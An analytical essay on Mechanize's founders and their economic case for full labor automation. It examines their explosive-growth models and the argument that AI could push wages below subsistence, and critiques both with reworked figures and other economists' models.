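# Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett on full automation, falling wages and who owns the output

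## Who are these researchers, and why do they want all labor automated?

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett are AI forecasters who expect AI to eventually do every job that people now do for pay. They think this would make the economy grow about ten times faster than rich economies grow today, and that it might push wages below what a person needs to live. They think most people would still be better off, because income from assets and from government would replace wages. Many economists have modeled machines that replace workers, but these three also founded a company, Mechanize, to speed up that automation.

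### Epoch AI and Mechanize

The three worked together at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and forecasts their effects. Besiroglu co-founded it in 2022, according to Fortune. Before that, he was a research scientist at MIT and led strategy and operations at the forecasting platform Metaculus, where Barnett worked as a data scientist, according to the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote a long review of the arguments for and against explosive growth, meaning world output rising by 30% or more in a year. In January 2025, Barnett published an article on how AI could drive wages below subsistence. Most of the economics in their case comes from these two texts, both of which predate the company.

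Mechanize launched on 17 April 2025. Epoch is a separate organization and continued without Mechanize's founders. Besiroglu left to run Mechanize, and Epoch's page for a 2025 podcast by Erdil and Barnett lists both as former employees. In October 2025 Mechanize published two essays. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) explained why they think full automation will come and why they welcome it. *Life after work* discussed how people would live without wages.

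Mechanize sells simulated workplaces for training AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. AI companies train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, receives a grade, and shifts toward whatever earned better grades. Mechanize supplies the tasks and graders by building mock digital offices, with software development as the first target (The Decoder, *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*). The founders also wanted to cover the messier parts of jobs, such as long tasks with no clear test of success, or a change of priorities after an interruption. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) measured the market by the world's total wages, around $60 trillion a year, of which American workers receive about $18 trillion.

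Investors valued Mechanize at $500 million in early 2026, when it raised $9.1 million. That August, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Google was discussing paying around $1.5 billion for a non-exclusive license to the technology and hiring some of the staff. By 12 September Google had closed a deal, according to Sina's *Google completes talent acquisition of Mechanize* (2026, in Chinese). Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in August, more than ten engineers had also moved, and Guive Assadi was now running what remained of Mechanize. In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduced Erdil as a DeepMind researcher too, so at least two of the three founders now work for one of the largest AI developers.

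### The vocabulary

Compute means both the hardware on which AI systems train and run and the calculations it performs. Barnett uses artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mean technology that can replace human workers in every labor task, including physical ones. Full automation is the state in which machines can do all paid work more cheaply than people.

Economists call machines an accumulable factor, an input to production that investors can increase by spending money. A company can order ten thousand more chips, but spending can't increase the number of adults in the same way or add much land. This explains the interest in compute. Once a chip can do a worker's job, investors can add labor about as fast as builders can put up a data center.

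The marginal product of labor is the extra output from one more worker. In a competitive market it sets the wage, because an employer who pays more loses money on the hire, and one who pays less loses the worker to a rival. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to wages, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of assets. The $18 trillion in the launch announcement is roughly the American labor share in dollars. Mechanize proposed to help turn those wages into sales of AI, though AI sold for less than the wages it replaces will bring in less than $18 trillion for the same work.

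### Why they think automation is inevitable

Barnett and colleagues start their argument by picturing technology as a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or electric lights before generating electricity. They argue that once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon takes the next step, and it matters little who does.

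Their evidence is simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminum in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a telephone patent on 14 February 1876, the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design. The researchers also fit AI into this pattern. By their estimate, enough compute to train a model at the level of GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

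They also compare whole societies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed apart from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet Aztecs and Spaniards both had irrigation, street grids, currency, a concept of zero, a hereditary nobility and tax collectors.

This is decent evidence about when inventions arrive, but much weaker evidence about what people do with them afterwards. Bell and Gray filed on the same day and Bell got the patent, so the state of electrical engineering may have determined when the telephone was invented, but not who would own it. The founders' promise of a good life without wages depends on ownership. The Aztec comparison lists resemblances but leaves out the steel, guns and ocean-going ships that the Spaniards had and the Aztecs lacked. The sample is also biased, because a list of things that people invented twice cannot include anything that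 a society could have developed but never did.

Barnett and colleagues argue that governments can successfully refuse a technology only where a good substitute exists. Countries can restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, so states built and kept them despite international efforts against proliferation. They also cite Britain's nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, and American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. They admit that human cloning is an exception, but say it would take decades, if not centuries, to give a country any competitive edge, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

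The nuclear case seems to me^

 to prove less than they want. Nine states hold nuclear weapons some eighty years after the first test, although many more have the industry to build them. Controls that never reached zero still helped decide who has the bomb. The historical cases also differ in how easily the thing copies: encryption software spread over the internet for almost nothing, while bomb fuel needs large plants that inspectors can find. Advanced AI has something of both, because a finished model is a file, but running it as a workforce takes a great deal of visible hardware.

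Lastly, Barnett and colleagues argue that AI that replaces workers will beat AI that assists them in the long run. They use cleaning as an example. If a cleaner gets a vacuum or a robotic arm, every room still needs a person in it, but a thousand robots that clean on their own can clean a thousand rooms with no workers. They think the same logic covers virtually every job.

The point about scale is right, but the example leaves out the robot's cost per room, which affects whether firms would choose it. A weaker claim is enough for their argument. If replacing workers is profitable in most jobs, countries that allow it will outgrow countries that don't, and the others will be under strong pressure to follow. Estimates of how strong depend on the growth models.

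### Why they want it sooner

Even if all of that is correct, it doesn't follow that anyone should hurry. Barnett and colleagues concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible" even for a transformative technology. So to justify haste, they need to compare what the world gains from each year of earlier arrival with what it loses by having a year less to prepare. They argue for the gains at length: material abundance, cures that extend billions of lives, an end to chronic pain, sharper minds and better moods. The only reason for delay they discuss is the wish to keep human labor relevant.

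Barnett and colleagues don't estimate how much delaying full automation would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but a rough calculation shows how much it would need to. About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. If full automation ended all death on the day it arrived, which is far more than the founders claim, a year's delay would mean about 60 million more deaths. Counting only people alive now, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, only if the extra year of preparation cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about three quarters of a percentage point.

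Their inevitability argument also weakens their appeal for help. If Bell's lawyer had not filed his patent application on 14 February 1876, the world would have had Gray's telephone instead. The more AI resembles the telephone, the less any one company can hasten its benefits or harms. The essay ends by inviting readers to "help accelerate the inevitable" by joining Mechanize as software engineers, but an engineer persuaded by the inevitability argument has less reason to think the job makes a difference.

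Critics had raised the issue of preparation months earlier, at the launch. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *You Better Mechanize* (2025). Jan Kulveit objected that the founders wanted full automation as soon as possible without a solution to gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people will slowly lose influence as AI takes over the work that made them necessary. Anthony Aguirre expected "a huge loss for most humans" and a push toward runaway AI. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

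Some of these angry critics assumed that the founders had belonged to the AI safety movement. Besiroglu disputed that, and Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, recalled that they never seemed opposed to acceleration. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh even welcomed the company, hoping for specialized AI instead of general superintelligence. Richard Ngo replied that he had rarely heard a company pitch a less specialized product. Ngo's argument is stronger, because the founders wanted to teach agents to plan, coordinate and recover from setbacks in any job.

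Mowshowitz traced the dispute to disagreement over when superintelligence (AI far beyond any human expert) will arrive. If it is decades away, he allowed, automating ordinary work mostly yields useful products, and speeding it up could make sense. If it is close, the same training material helps build the dangerous systems and leaves less time to prepare for them. On this view, whether the founders' work is justified depends largely on whether their forecasts are right.

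Their commercial interest also matters, at least as a reason to check the forecasts. Mechanize earns money when AI companies want to automate more jobs. Patel, who interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu at length on his podcast around the launch, disclosed that he had invested in the company. But Barnett's article on falling wages, published three months before the launch, suggests that their whole case isn't a sales pitch, since it would make poor marketing.

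### How soon they expect it

In 2025 the founders thought full automation was still a long way off. Erdil told Patel that AI able to do literally everything a remote worker can do might arrive around 2045, and Besiroglu guessed about five years sooner. On Epoch's podcast the same year, Erdil gave 30 years for much the same milestone, about a decade longer. Erdil and Barnett also estimated when economic growth would exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. For 30% growth, Barnett said 20 years or slightly more, partly because he was only 70 to 80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would produce it.

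These forecasts depend heavily on compute. Besiroglu told Patel that training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in about a decade, and that a major new ability, such as fluent language, had appeared with roughly every three orders of magnitude. Perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude remained before data centers, chip factories and power supply would take a sizable part of world output. If AI needs several more such abilities to do all remote work, progress will slow before it can. Mowshowitz answered that developers keep getting more out of the same hardware.

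Erdil and Barnett also thought that observers overrate feats like advanced mathematics, which few jobs require, and underrate the ordinary skills needed to assemble furniture or finish a long task on a computer. This belief explains Mechanize's choice of product.

Erdil now expects full automation sooner than he once did. In November 2026 his median date was 2040, according to Patel. He also put the chance of a software-only singularity within three years at 10 to 20%. In such a singularity, AI systems speed up AI research on a fixed stock of compute, and each improvement brings the next one sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took part in the same discussion, put the chance above 50%. In 2025 Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if AI could finish an unfamiliar new game from the online store Steam. Erdil now expects AI to beat any game on Steam by 2027.

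By Mowshowitz's reasoning, a chance of that size makes haste harder to defend than a 2045 timeline did. Patel also reported that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on the need for a sensible plan, and on not antagonizing China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. That is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that humanity will develop the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now", unless a treaty counts as another barrier that only delays them.

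## Why would AI workers make the economy grow ten times faster?

Economies grow partly because firms invest some of their income in machines, which produce more income. But the supply of workers limits this growth. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a 2023 review revised in July 2024, Erdil and Besiroglu ask what would happen if AI removed that limit. They define explosive growth as a 30% rise above the previous record, so a rebound from a crash doesn't qualify. They give three arguments for expecting such growth and examine nine against it.

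### Ideas and reinvestment

In their simplest model, output is Y = A × K^β. A is the level of technology, and K is everything investors can add to, which includes workers after full automation. The exponent β gives the returns to scale. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output, which seems natural if you imagine copying every factory and its staff.

Technology improves through research, but ideas get harder to find. In the model, the growth rate of technology, A, is proportional to I^λ / A^φ, where I is spending on research. The ratio λ/φ measures how much additional research raises A in the long run. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on US productivity, so doubling research spending eventually raises A by about 25%.

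Growth accelerates whenever λ/φ + β is greater than 1. Since λ/φ is about 0.32, β has to exceed 0.68. Today β is only about 0.3, because K covers only ordinary capital while the supply of people is fixed. Automation adds labor's exponent of 0.7, which raises β to 1. Doubling all inputs, including research, then multiplies output by about 2.5, and the extra output funds a larger round of investment.

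The same theory fits the past fairly well. For most of history, better technology fed more people, who had more ideas, and economic growth sped up. Once population growth slowed in the twentieth century, economic growth stopped accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that institutions may explain history better, in which case adding workers would raise growth less.

The condition doesn't determine how soon growth would reach 30%. With β at 1, K grows at the savings rate multiplied by A, so better technology alone makes growth ten times faster only after A has risen tenfold. AI workers have to be cheap for growth to reach 30% quickly.

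### The price of an AI worker

To isolate that effect, Erdil and Besiroglu assume no new technology. Output is now A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, where L counts both human and digital workers and K is ordinary capital. They set A to match the United States in 2019, which had output of $20 trillion, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. The economy saves a fraction s of its output and spends it on ordinary capital and on AI workers, which cost c dollars each. Growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes to AI workers. With that split, and ignoring depreciation, growth reaches 30% a year if c is at most $150,000 × s^(10/7).

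They estimate c from the human brain. Joseph Carlsmith's best guess is that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²² a year. A dollar buys about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which gives $15,000 per worker. At that price the economy needs to save about 20% of its output, similar to historical saving rates in Western countries.

In the model, the best mix pairs each $15,000 AI worker with about $6,400 of ordinary capital, and together they produce about $32,000 a year. Each dollar invested therefore produces about $1.50 a year, and reinvesting a fifth of that makes the economy grow by 30% a year.

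The result is very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power. At 10¹⁶ operations a second, the high end of Carlsmith's range, a worker costs $150,000 and the required savings rate is 100%, so nobody could consume anything. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely at that price. But they estimated that hardware prices were halving every 2.5 years, which would cut the cost to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

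The review also gets the units wrong. Its hardware footnote assumes an Nvidia H100 chip that costs $30,000, runs at 40% of its peak speed for three years and uses $30,000 of energy. Dividing the chip's lifetime operations by the $60,000 total gives operations per dollar, but the review labels the result operations per dollar per year. The $15,000 is therefore the cost of running a worker for one year, while the model requires the up-front price of adding one.

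The footnote's figures imply that one worker needs about 0.6 of an H100, or $19,000 of hardware. A chip that lasts three years also loses about a third of its value annually, far more than the main calculation allows. But the review compares a brain running all year with an employee who works only part of each day. A machine that never stops supplies the hours of 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, which cuts the hardware cost per full-time worker to about $4,500. These errors happen to cancel, and correcting them all, with 5% depreciation on other capital, gives a required savings rate of roughly 16%.

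I think the bigger problem is the ordinary capital. The average American worker in 2019 had about $390,000 of it, including buildings, while the model's AI worker has $6,400. AI workers can produce so much with so little in the model because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and capital, so extra workers can easily make up for missing equipment. Elsewhere in the review, Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates for the US economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Rerunning their calculation with those values, at the same $15,000 and 20% savings, gives growth of 10 to 24% a year. At an elasticity of 0.5, even free AI workers would bring growth to only 19%. That would still be extraordinary, but cheaper chips couldn't raise it further. Faster growth would require more saving, or technology that makes the equipment cheaper too.

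The model also leaves out robots. The review cites a source in which an industrial robot cost around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the required savings rate would be about 83%. Mass production should lower that price, and many jobs need no robot, but the calculation is most convincing for office work.

Erdil and Besiroglu also raise a doubt about their own argument. A world with twice as many people produces about twice as much, but each person may be no richer. If AI workers don't consume, the same number of humans must consume all the extra output, which might require better products and not just more of them. They reply that bringing everyone up to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology.

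### What has happened to the price since

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year. If the price of an AI worker fell that fast, it would go from $150,000 to $15,000 in less than a year.

But an employer needs a finished job, and Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Newer models reason at length before they answer, so they use more tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies bill for, and this increase outweighed the fall in the price per token. Adjusted for model quality, token prices fell by about half each year, much less than 13-fold. Excluding quality benchmarks that showed signs that models had trained on the test questions changed this estimate substantially.

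The review also leaves out the effect of demand on the price of computation. Epoch AI's researchers now expect a shortage. They project that, if current trends continue, demand for long agent tasks will raise the price of the best models, and everyday users will move to smaller ones.

The number of possible AI workers has grown quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers. By the review's conversion, the AI chips reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) could alone run about 24 million simulated brains, which would supply the hours of 100 million full-time employees if they never stopped.

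*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts actual AI systems instead of brains, using projected shipments of memory, the scarcest component, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. Running nonstop on those chips, the best current models would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. A cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, could match the hours of 8 billion. Capacity is also growing much faster than 30% a year. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* attributes much of that 4.6-fold increase to something other than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold.

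These are hours of the work today's agents can do, so they don't show that AI could replace that many people. The agents aren't especially cheap either. Li and Bye calculated that selling a fifth of this capacity at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. All the chips together could run 33 to 171 million agents at once, so a fifth of them could run at most about 34 million. Dividing $2.6 trillion by 34 million gives a price of at least $76,000 a year for one agent running continuously, about five times the review's figure. Some of this is the seller's margin, so the true cost to the economy is lower.

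### A one-off jump

Growth could also pass 30% for a while if automation caused a single large, rapid rise in output. Erdil and Besiroglu model the economy as a range of tasks that all need doing. The more negative the parameter ρ, the more a shortage in one task holds back the rest. If people still do a fraction f of the tasks and AI does the others in unlimited quantity, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ).

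With f at 10% and ρ at −1, output rises a hundredfold. Unlimited work on the automated 90% of tasks multiplies output by ten. The people who used to do those tasks then move to the remaining 10%, which gives those tasks ten times as much labor and raises output tenfold again.

This result depends heavily on AI input being unlimited. If AI supplied only ten times today's input on the automated tasks, output would rise tenfold, and with a hundred times it would rise about 53-fold. The 700 million full-time equivalents at the top of Li and Bye's range for the best models are far fewer than the world's human workers. Erdil and Besiroglu also take their values of ρ from studies of how easily machines replace workers, which may differ from how easily one task replaces another. They call this the least robust of their arguments.

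Speed matters too. A hundredfold rise averages 30% a year if it takes about 18 years. If it takes 40, the average is 12%.

### Nine objections

Many economists doubt that AI can speed up growth this much, while many people who work on AI expect it to. Clancy and Besiroglu debated the question from those two sides in *The Great Inflection?*. A common reason for doubt is the Baumol effect. As machines make some things cheap, the tasks they can't do take up more of the economy and limit its growth. Several of the review's nine objections are versions of this. The table gives the chance, according to Erdil and Besiroglu, that each objection blocks explosive growth, using the ranges in their appendix.

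| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Their main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation restricts AI | 10–33% | The gains are too large for every country to refuse |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% | There is room for output to grow about a hundredfold |
| Automation is slow | 10–33% | The last tasks bring the largest gains |
| AI doesn't reliably do what people want | 10–33% | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
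| Statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Agencies would adapt |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | Cheap digital workers could be enough |
| People prefer human-made goods | 1–10% | The preference would have to cover too many tasks |
| Earlier technologies didn't accelerate growth | 1–10% | None of them made labor accumulable |
| Physical laws limit output | 1–10% | Those limits are still very far away |

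Erdil and Besiroglu admit that AI's need for large amounts of compute makes it easier for governments to regulate, because the largest training runs are hard to hide. They expect this advantage to shrink as algorithms and chips improve, until enforcement would require monitoring a huge number of small computers. They think blocking explosive growth would take decades of global coordination.

That seems too demanding. Rules can keep growth below 30% without stopping automation, as long as they spread it over more time. If hospitals, courts and building authorities each took a few extra decades to let AI work unsupervised, no treaty would be needed. Countries with looser rules would grow faster, but world output would still rise more slowly than the models predict.

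According to the review, about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land are built up, and the Earth receives about a thousand times more solar energy than people use. Without gains in efficiency, growth of 30% a year would fill all the habitable land, including farms and forests, in about 16 years. So land doesn't prevent explosive growth from starting, but it could end it fairly soon.

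Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate the odds of a bottleneck nobody has thought of. Growth has become about 30 times faster since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck, population growth, appeared along the way. From this they get a 40% chance that another appears before growth accelerates tenfold again. They then lower that figure, partly because China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and once reached about 15%, so growth of 30% would only double the record. But China could import machines and copy technology from richer countries, which the world as a whole cannot do.

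I think the most serious objection is that automation could be slow. Some tasks, especially physical ones, might need vastly more compute and data than others. Erdil and Besiroglu think the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years. If output rose a hundredfold over that period, growth would average well below 30% a year. They reply that most of the growth would come late, because each unautomated task holds back all the others and automating the last few would release most of the gains. That final burst of growth depends on AI eventually automating every task, and it wouldn't happen if people kept doing a tenth of them permanently.

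They also derive those 30 to 40 years from how fast developers can scale up AI, but organizations may change more slowly. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. If they are right, cheap and capable AI workers could exist for a long time before growth speeds up.

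### About even odds, but of what?

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which on their scale means 33 to 66%. In the discussion, they give this probability on the condition that AGI arrives this century, but in the introduction they give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth both happen. These are compatible only if AGI this century is very likely or the conditional probability is near the top of the range. Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report they build on, tentatively gave 30%, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI.

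Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth even odds, but if the nine objections they consider were independent, the midpoints of their probability ranges would imply about a one in four chance that none of them blocks it. They argue that the objections tend to fail together, because very capable AI would find ways around many bottlenecks at once. That is reasonable, but it means the even odds depend on a judgment about how useful great intelligence is, which the models don't settle.

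### A fuller model, and the economy in 2026

In March 2025 Epoch published *GATE*, a model that fills some of these gaps. It links the compute that goes into AI to the tasks AI can automate, and those tasks to economic growth. Investment in GATE responds to conditions as AI improves, whereas the review fixed the savings rate in advance. The model also includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of building up capital quickly, which matter if equipment is the bottleneck. An online version lets users change the assumptions and try out policies. The model is a tool for exploring scenarios, and its results depend on what users put in.

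Growth has not come close to 30% so far, and investment is still far below what the review's model requires. At a savings rate of 20%, with 70% of investment going to AI workers, an economy would spend 14% of its output on them. In the first quarter of 2026, US investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of GDP, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

Official statistics miss some of the effect. Epoch estimates that they understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income Nvidia generates in the country. It says the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. Erdil and Besiroglu had thought it unlikely that statistical agencies would make large, predictable errors. An error of 2 points would be serious in an economy that normally grows by 2 or 3% a year, but it couldn't hide growth of 30%.

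## Could wages fall below what a person needs to live?

Fast economic growth doesn't guarantee good pay. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) put the chance that human wages crash below subsistence at about 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. He expects people to have other income, so this is not a forecast of their welfare. In October, he and his co-founders used stronger terms in *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), writing that economic theory suggests full automation "will cause wages to collapse", potentially below subsistence.

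Economic theory supports a less certain conclusion. In nearly every growth model, wages shrink to a tiny share of total income after full automation, but they can still be good wages if total income grows enough.

### Barnett's argument

Barnett uses the same kind of formula as Erdil and Besiroglu, Y = A × L^a × K^b, where Y is output, A is technology, K is capital and L is labor, which again includes AI workers. Both a and b are less than 1. The wage is the marginal product of labor, a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Because a is less than 1, adding workers, human or AI, lowers wages unless capital or technology grows too.

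In the short run, AI workers may multiply faster than the factories and railways they work with. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, but doubling the American railroad network would take huge amounts of planning and years of permits. If factories and railways lag far behind, each extra worker adds little and wages crash. Barnett calls this version of the argument imprecise, because AI would also build infrastructure and speed up research. He thinks new technology could keep wages stable or rising for years.

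He doesn't think it can do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, the fixed supply of land and energy becomes the limit. The economy then has decreasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling both labor and capital less than doubles output, so each worker produces less. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth kept pulling wages back to subsistence in this way.

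In preindustrial societies, when pay fell below subsistence, people died, and the shortage of workers pushed wages back up. AI workers don't need food, so companies can keep adding them until each one earns only its running costs, and a person doing the same work gets the same pay. Barnett expects those costs to end up below the cost of keeping a person alive, because AI doesn't get tired or lazy and so could do more with the same energy.

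Barnett's 1 in 3 odds of a wage crash by 2045 fit awkwardly with the rest of the article. He thinks technology will probably hold wages up for many years, even after AGI is in wide use. AGI also has to arrive first, and on Epoch's podcast he said 30% growth was 20 years away or slightly more. A crash by 2045 would probably require AGI to come early and technology to hold wages up only briefly. Barnett calls his estimate somewhat low, and says it already allows for regulation, a preference for human workers and distrust of AI managers.

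### How far would labor have to expand?

A made-up example shows how different the short-run and long-run arguments are. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.4, and the wage starts at 20 times subsistence. If AI multiplies the workforce by ten while capital stays fixed, the wage falls by 60%, to about 8 times subsistence. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage returns to its starting level.

If land has a share of 0.1 and b is reduced to 0.3, ten times the labor and ten times the capital on the same land lower the wage by only about 21%, and a 26% rise in productivity would cancel the loss. The table also includes a variation where extra workers can't easily make up for missing equipment and another where land matters less.

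| What stays fixed | Wage after a tenfold expansion | Expansion that brings the wage down to subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 60% lower | About 1,800-fold |
| Capital, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 | 95% lower | About 10-fold |
| Land, with a share of 0.1 | 21% lower | About 10¹³-fold |
| Land, with a share of 0.05 | 11% lower | About 10²⁶-fold |

An 1,800-fold expansion means about six trillion workers. The survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025) cites estimates that AI computing capacity doubles about every ten months. At that pace, the 100 million simulated full-time employees of January 2026 would grow to six trillion in about 13 years, well within Barnett's first horizon.

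But capital would have to grow during those 13 years too. At today's efficiency, six trillion AI workers would use roughly 50 times as much energy as the whole world does now, and an economy that could build that many power stations could also build factories. Wages in the formula depend on how far labor outgrows capital, and 1,800-fold is a very large gap.

The second row is more worrying. Barnett's formula, like Erdil and Besiroglu's, has an elasticity of substitution of 1. With the lower US estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, labor needs to outgrow capital only about 7- to 190-fold to bring this wage down to subsistence. So wages could crash in the next few decades more easily than Barnett's formula suggests, provided that equipment does lag.

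His long-run argument has the opposite problem, because the 10¹³-fold expansion it requires would take about 114 years even if labor and capital both grew by 30% a year. At today's efficiency, the expanded economy would also use about half the Sun's total energy output. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in today's economy below 5%, which makes the required expansion even larger. Land therefore can't bring average wages down to subsistence by 2125 unless it becomes far more important than it is today, which could happen if nothing else substitutes for it well.

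Rising land rents could hurt workers sooner by making food more expensive. In the example, a tenfold expansion raises the rent on each acre about eightfold while the wage falls by a fifth, so a day's pay rents only a tenth as much land. Better technology across the whole economy doesn't help with this because it raises wages and rents together, but growing food on less land would help. Barnett describes such a future, in which computer hardware competes with farms for space and a person's work no longer pays for enough to eat.

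### Comparative advantage

Barnett accepts the common reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, even if AI is better at everything. But he argues that comparative advantage only guarantees gains from trade, and that the resulting wage could still be too low to live on.

Suppose an AI can translate 100 pages or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can translate one page or cook one meal. Each meal the AI cooks means 10 fewer pages translated, while each meal the person cooks means only one fewer, so the person should cook. But if the AI costs five cents an hour to run, it can cook a meal for half a cent of labor, and nobody will pay the person more than that for an hour's cooking.

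Whether a person could live on half a cent an hour depends on what a meal costs besides labor. If labor were the only cost, an hour's work would still buy one meal, which is what the person could have cooked in that hour without AI. If data centers bid up the price of farmland until the ingredients cost 50 cents, a meal would take about 100 hours of work. The danger comes partly from cheap AI labor and partly from competition for things like farmland, which people need and nobody can produce more of.

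### Wages and the price of compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) makes the most careful case that average pay would hold up. He assumes that every kind of work can eventually be done with a finite amount of compute, and that compute keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, so all of that work is eventually automated. Some supplementary work may stay with people.

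From then on, a worker's wage is the value of the compute an AI would need to do her job. People in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise companies would automate those jobs too. Labor's share of income goes to zero because compute keeps growing while the number of people doesn't.

At current prices, that ceiling is not very high. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of $15,000 a year for a simulated worker that never stops comes to about $3,600 a year per full-time job, roughly three times the international extreme-poverty line of $3 a day. Today's agents cost $76,000 a year or more, which is at least $18,000 per job on the same basis. Wages would therefore be safer if compute were scarce than if it were cheap.

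Yet Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. If a small but representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked the old way, they would produce as much as they used to. In a competitive economy, moving them can't raise total output, so they must already have earned at least that much outside the zone.

The proof requires labor and compute to be the only scarce inputs, as Restrepo acknowledges. A real group of workers would need land for the zone, and would have to outbid the AI economy for it. They would also need buildings and machines, which run short in Barnett's short-run argument. Restrepo's assumption therefore rules out both of Barnett's routes to very low wages. In Restrepo's economy, more compute always brings proportionally more output, so the value of each unit of compute eventually stops falling. If land limits output, that value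 keeps falling and wages fall with it.

Restrepo replies that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if it didn't, the combined total of wages and land rents would still rise. But a worker who owns no land would receive only the wages, which could still fall.

His result also applies to workers as a group, and those in individual occupations can do much worse. If compute is the constraint, companies automate gradually and workers have time to move to other occupations. But when software is the constraint, a single breakthrough can suddenly automate the last task in an occupation, and pay immediately drops to the cost of the compute that does the same work.

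### A collapse before full automation

Wages could also collapse while people still have work that only they can do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to perform them. As computing improves, machines take over harder tasks. At first this raises wages, because people concentrate on the remaining tasks and have plenty of machines to support them.

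Once machines can do more than a certain share of tasks, too few human-only tasks remain to occupy everyone. Some people then have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage drops to what a machine earns for the same work. That share is K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labor, each measured by how much work it can do. With ten times as much capital as labor, it is 10/11, or about 91%. In one example with that ratio, wages rise until machines do a little over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. Rising pay during partial automation is therefore weak evidence that wages won't fall later.

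Investment can raise the threshold, so wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to saving. If full automation takes 20 years, Korinek and Suh find that wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of tasks it can't do. Wages collapse there too, then start to recover around year nine as investment catches up.

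They also add a fixed input, such as minerals, with a share of 10%. With this input, wages peak after about ten years and labor stops being scarce after 25, even when some tasks always remain for people. This supports Barnett's view of fixed resources. These changes come much sooner than in the worked example because investment in machines has diminishing returns.

The parameters in the main simulations imply that wages collapse to about 64% below their starting level. That would be a disaster for most households, but a typical worker in a rich country would still earn far more than they need to live.

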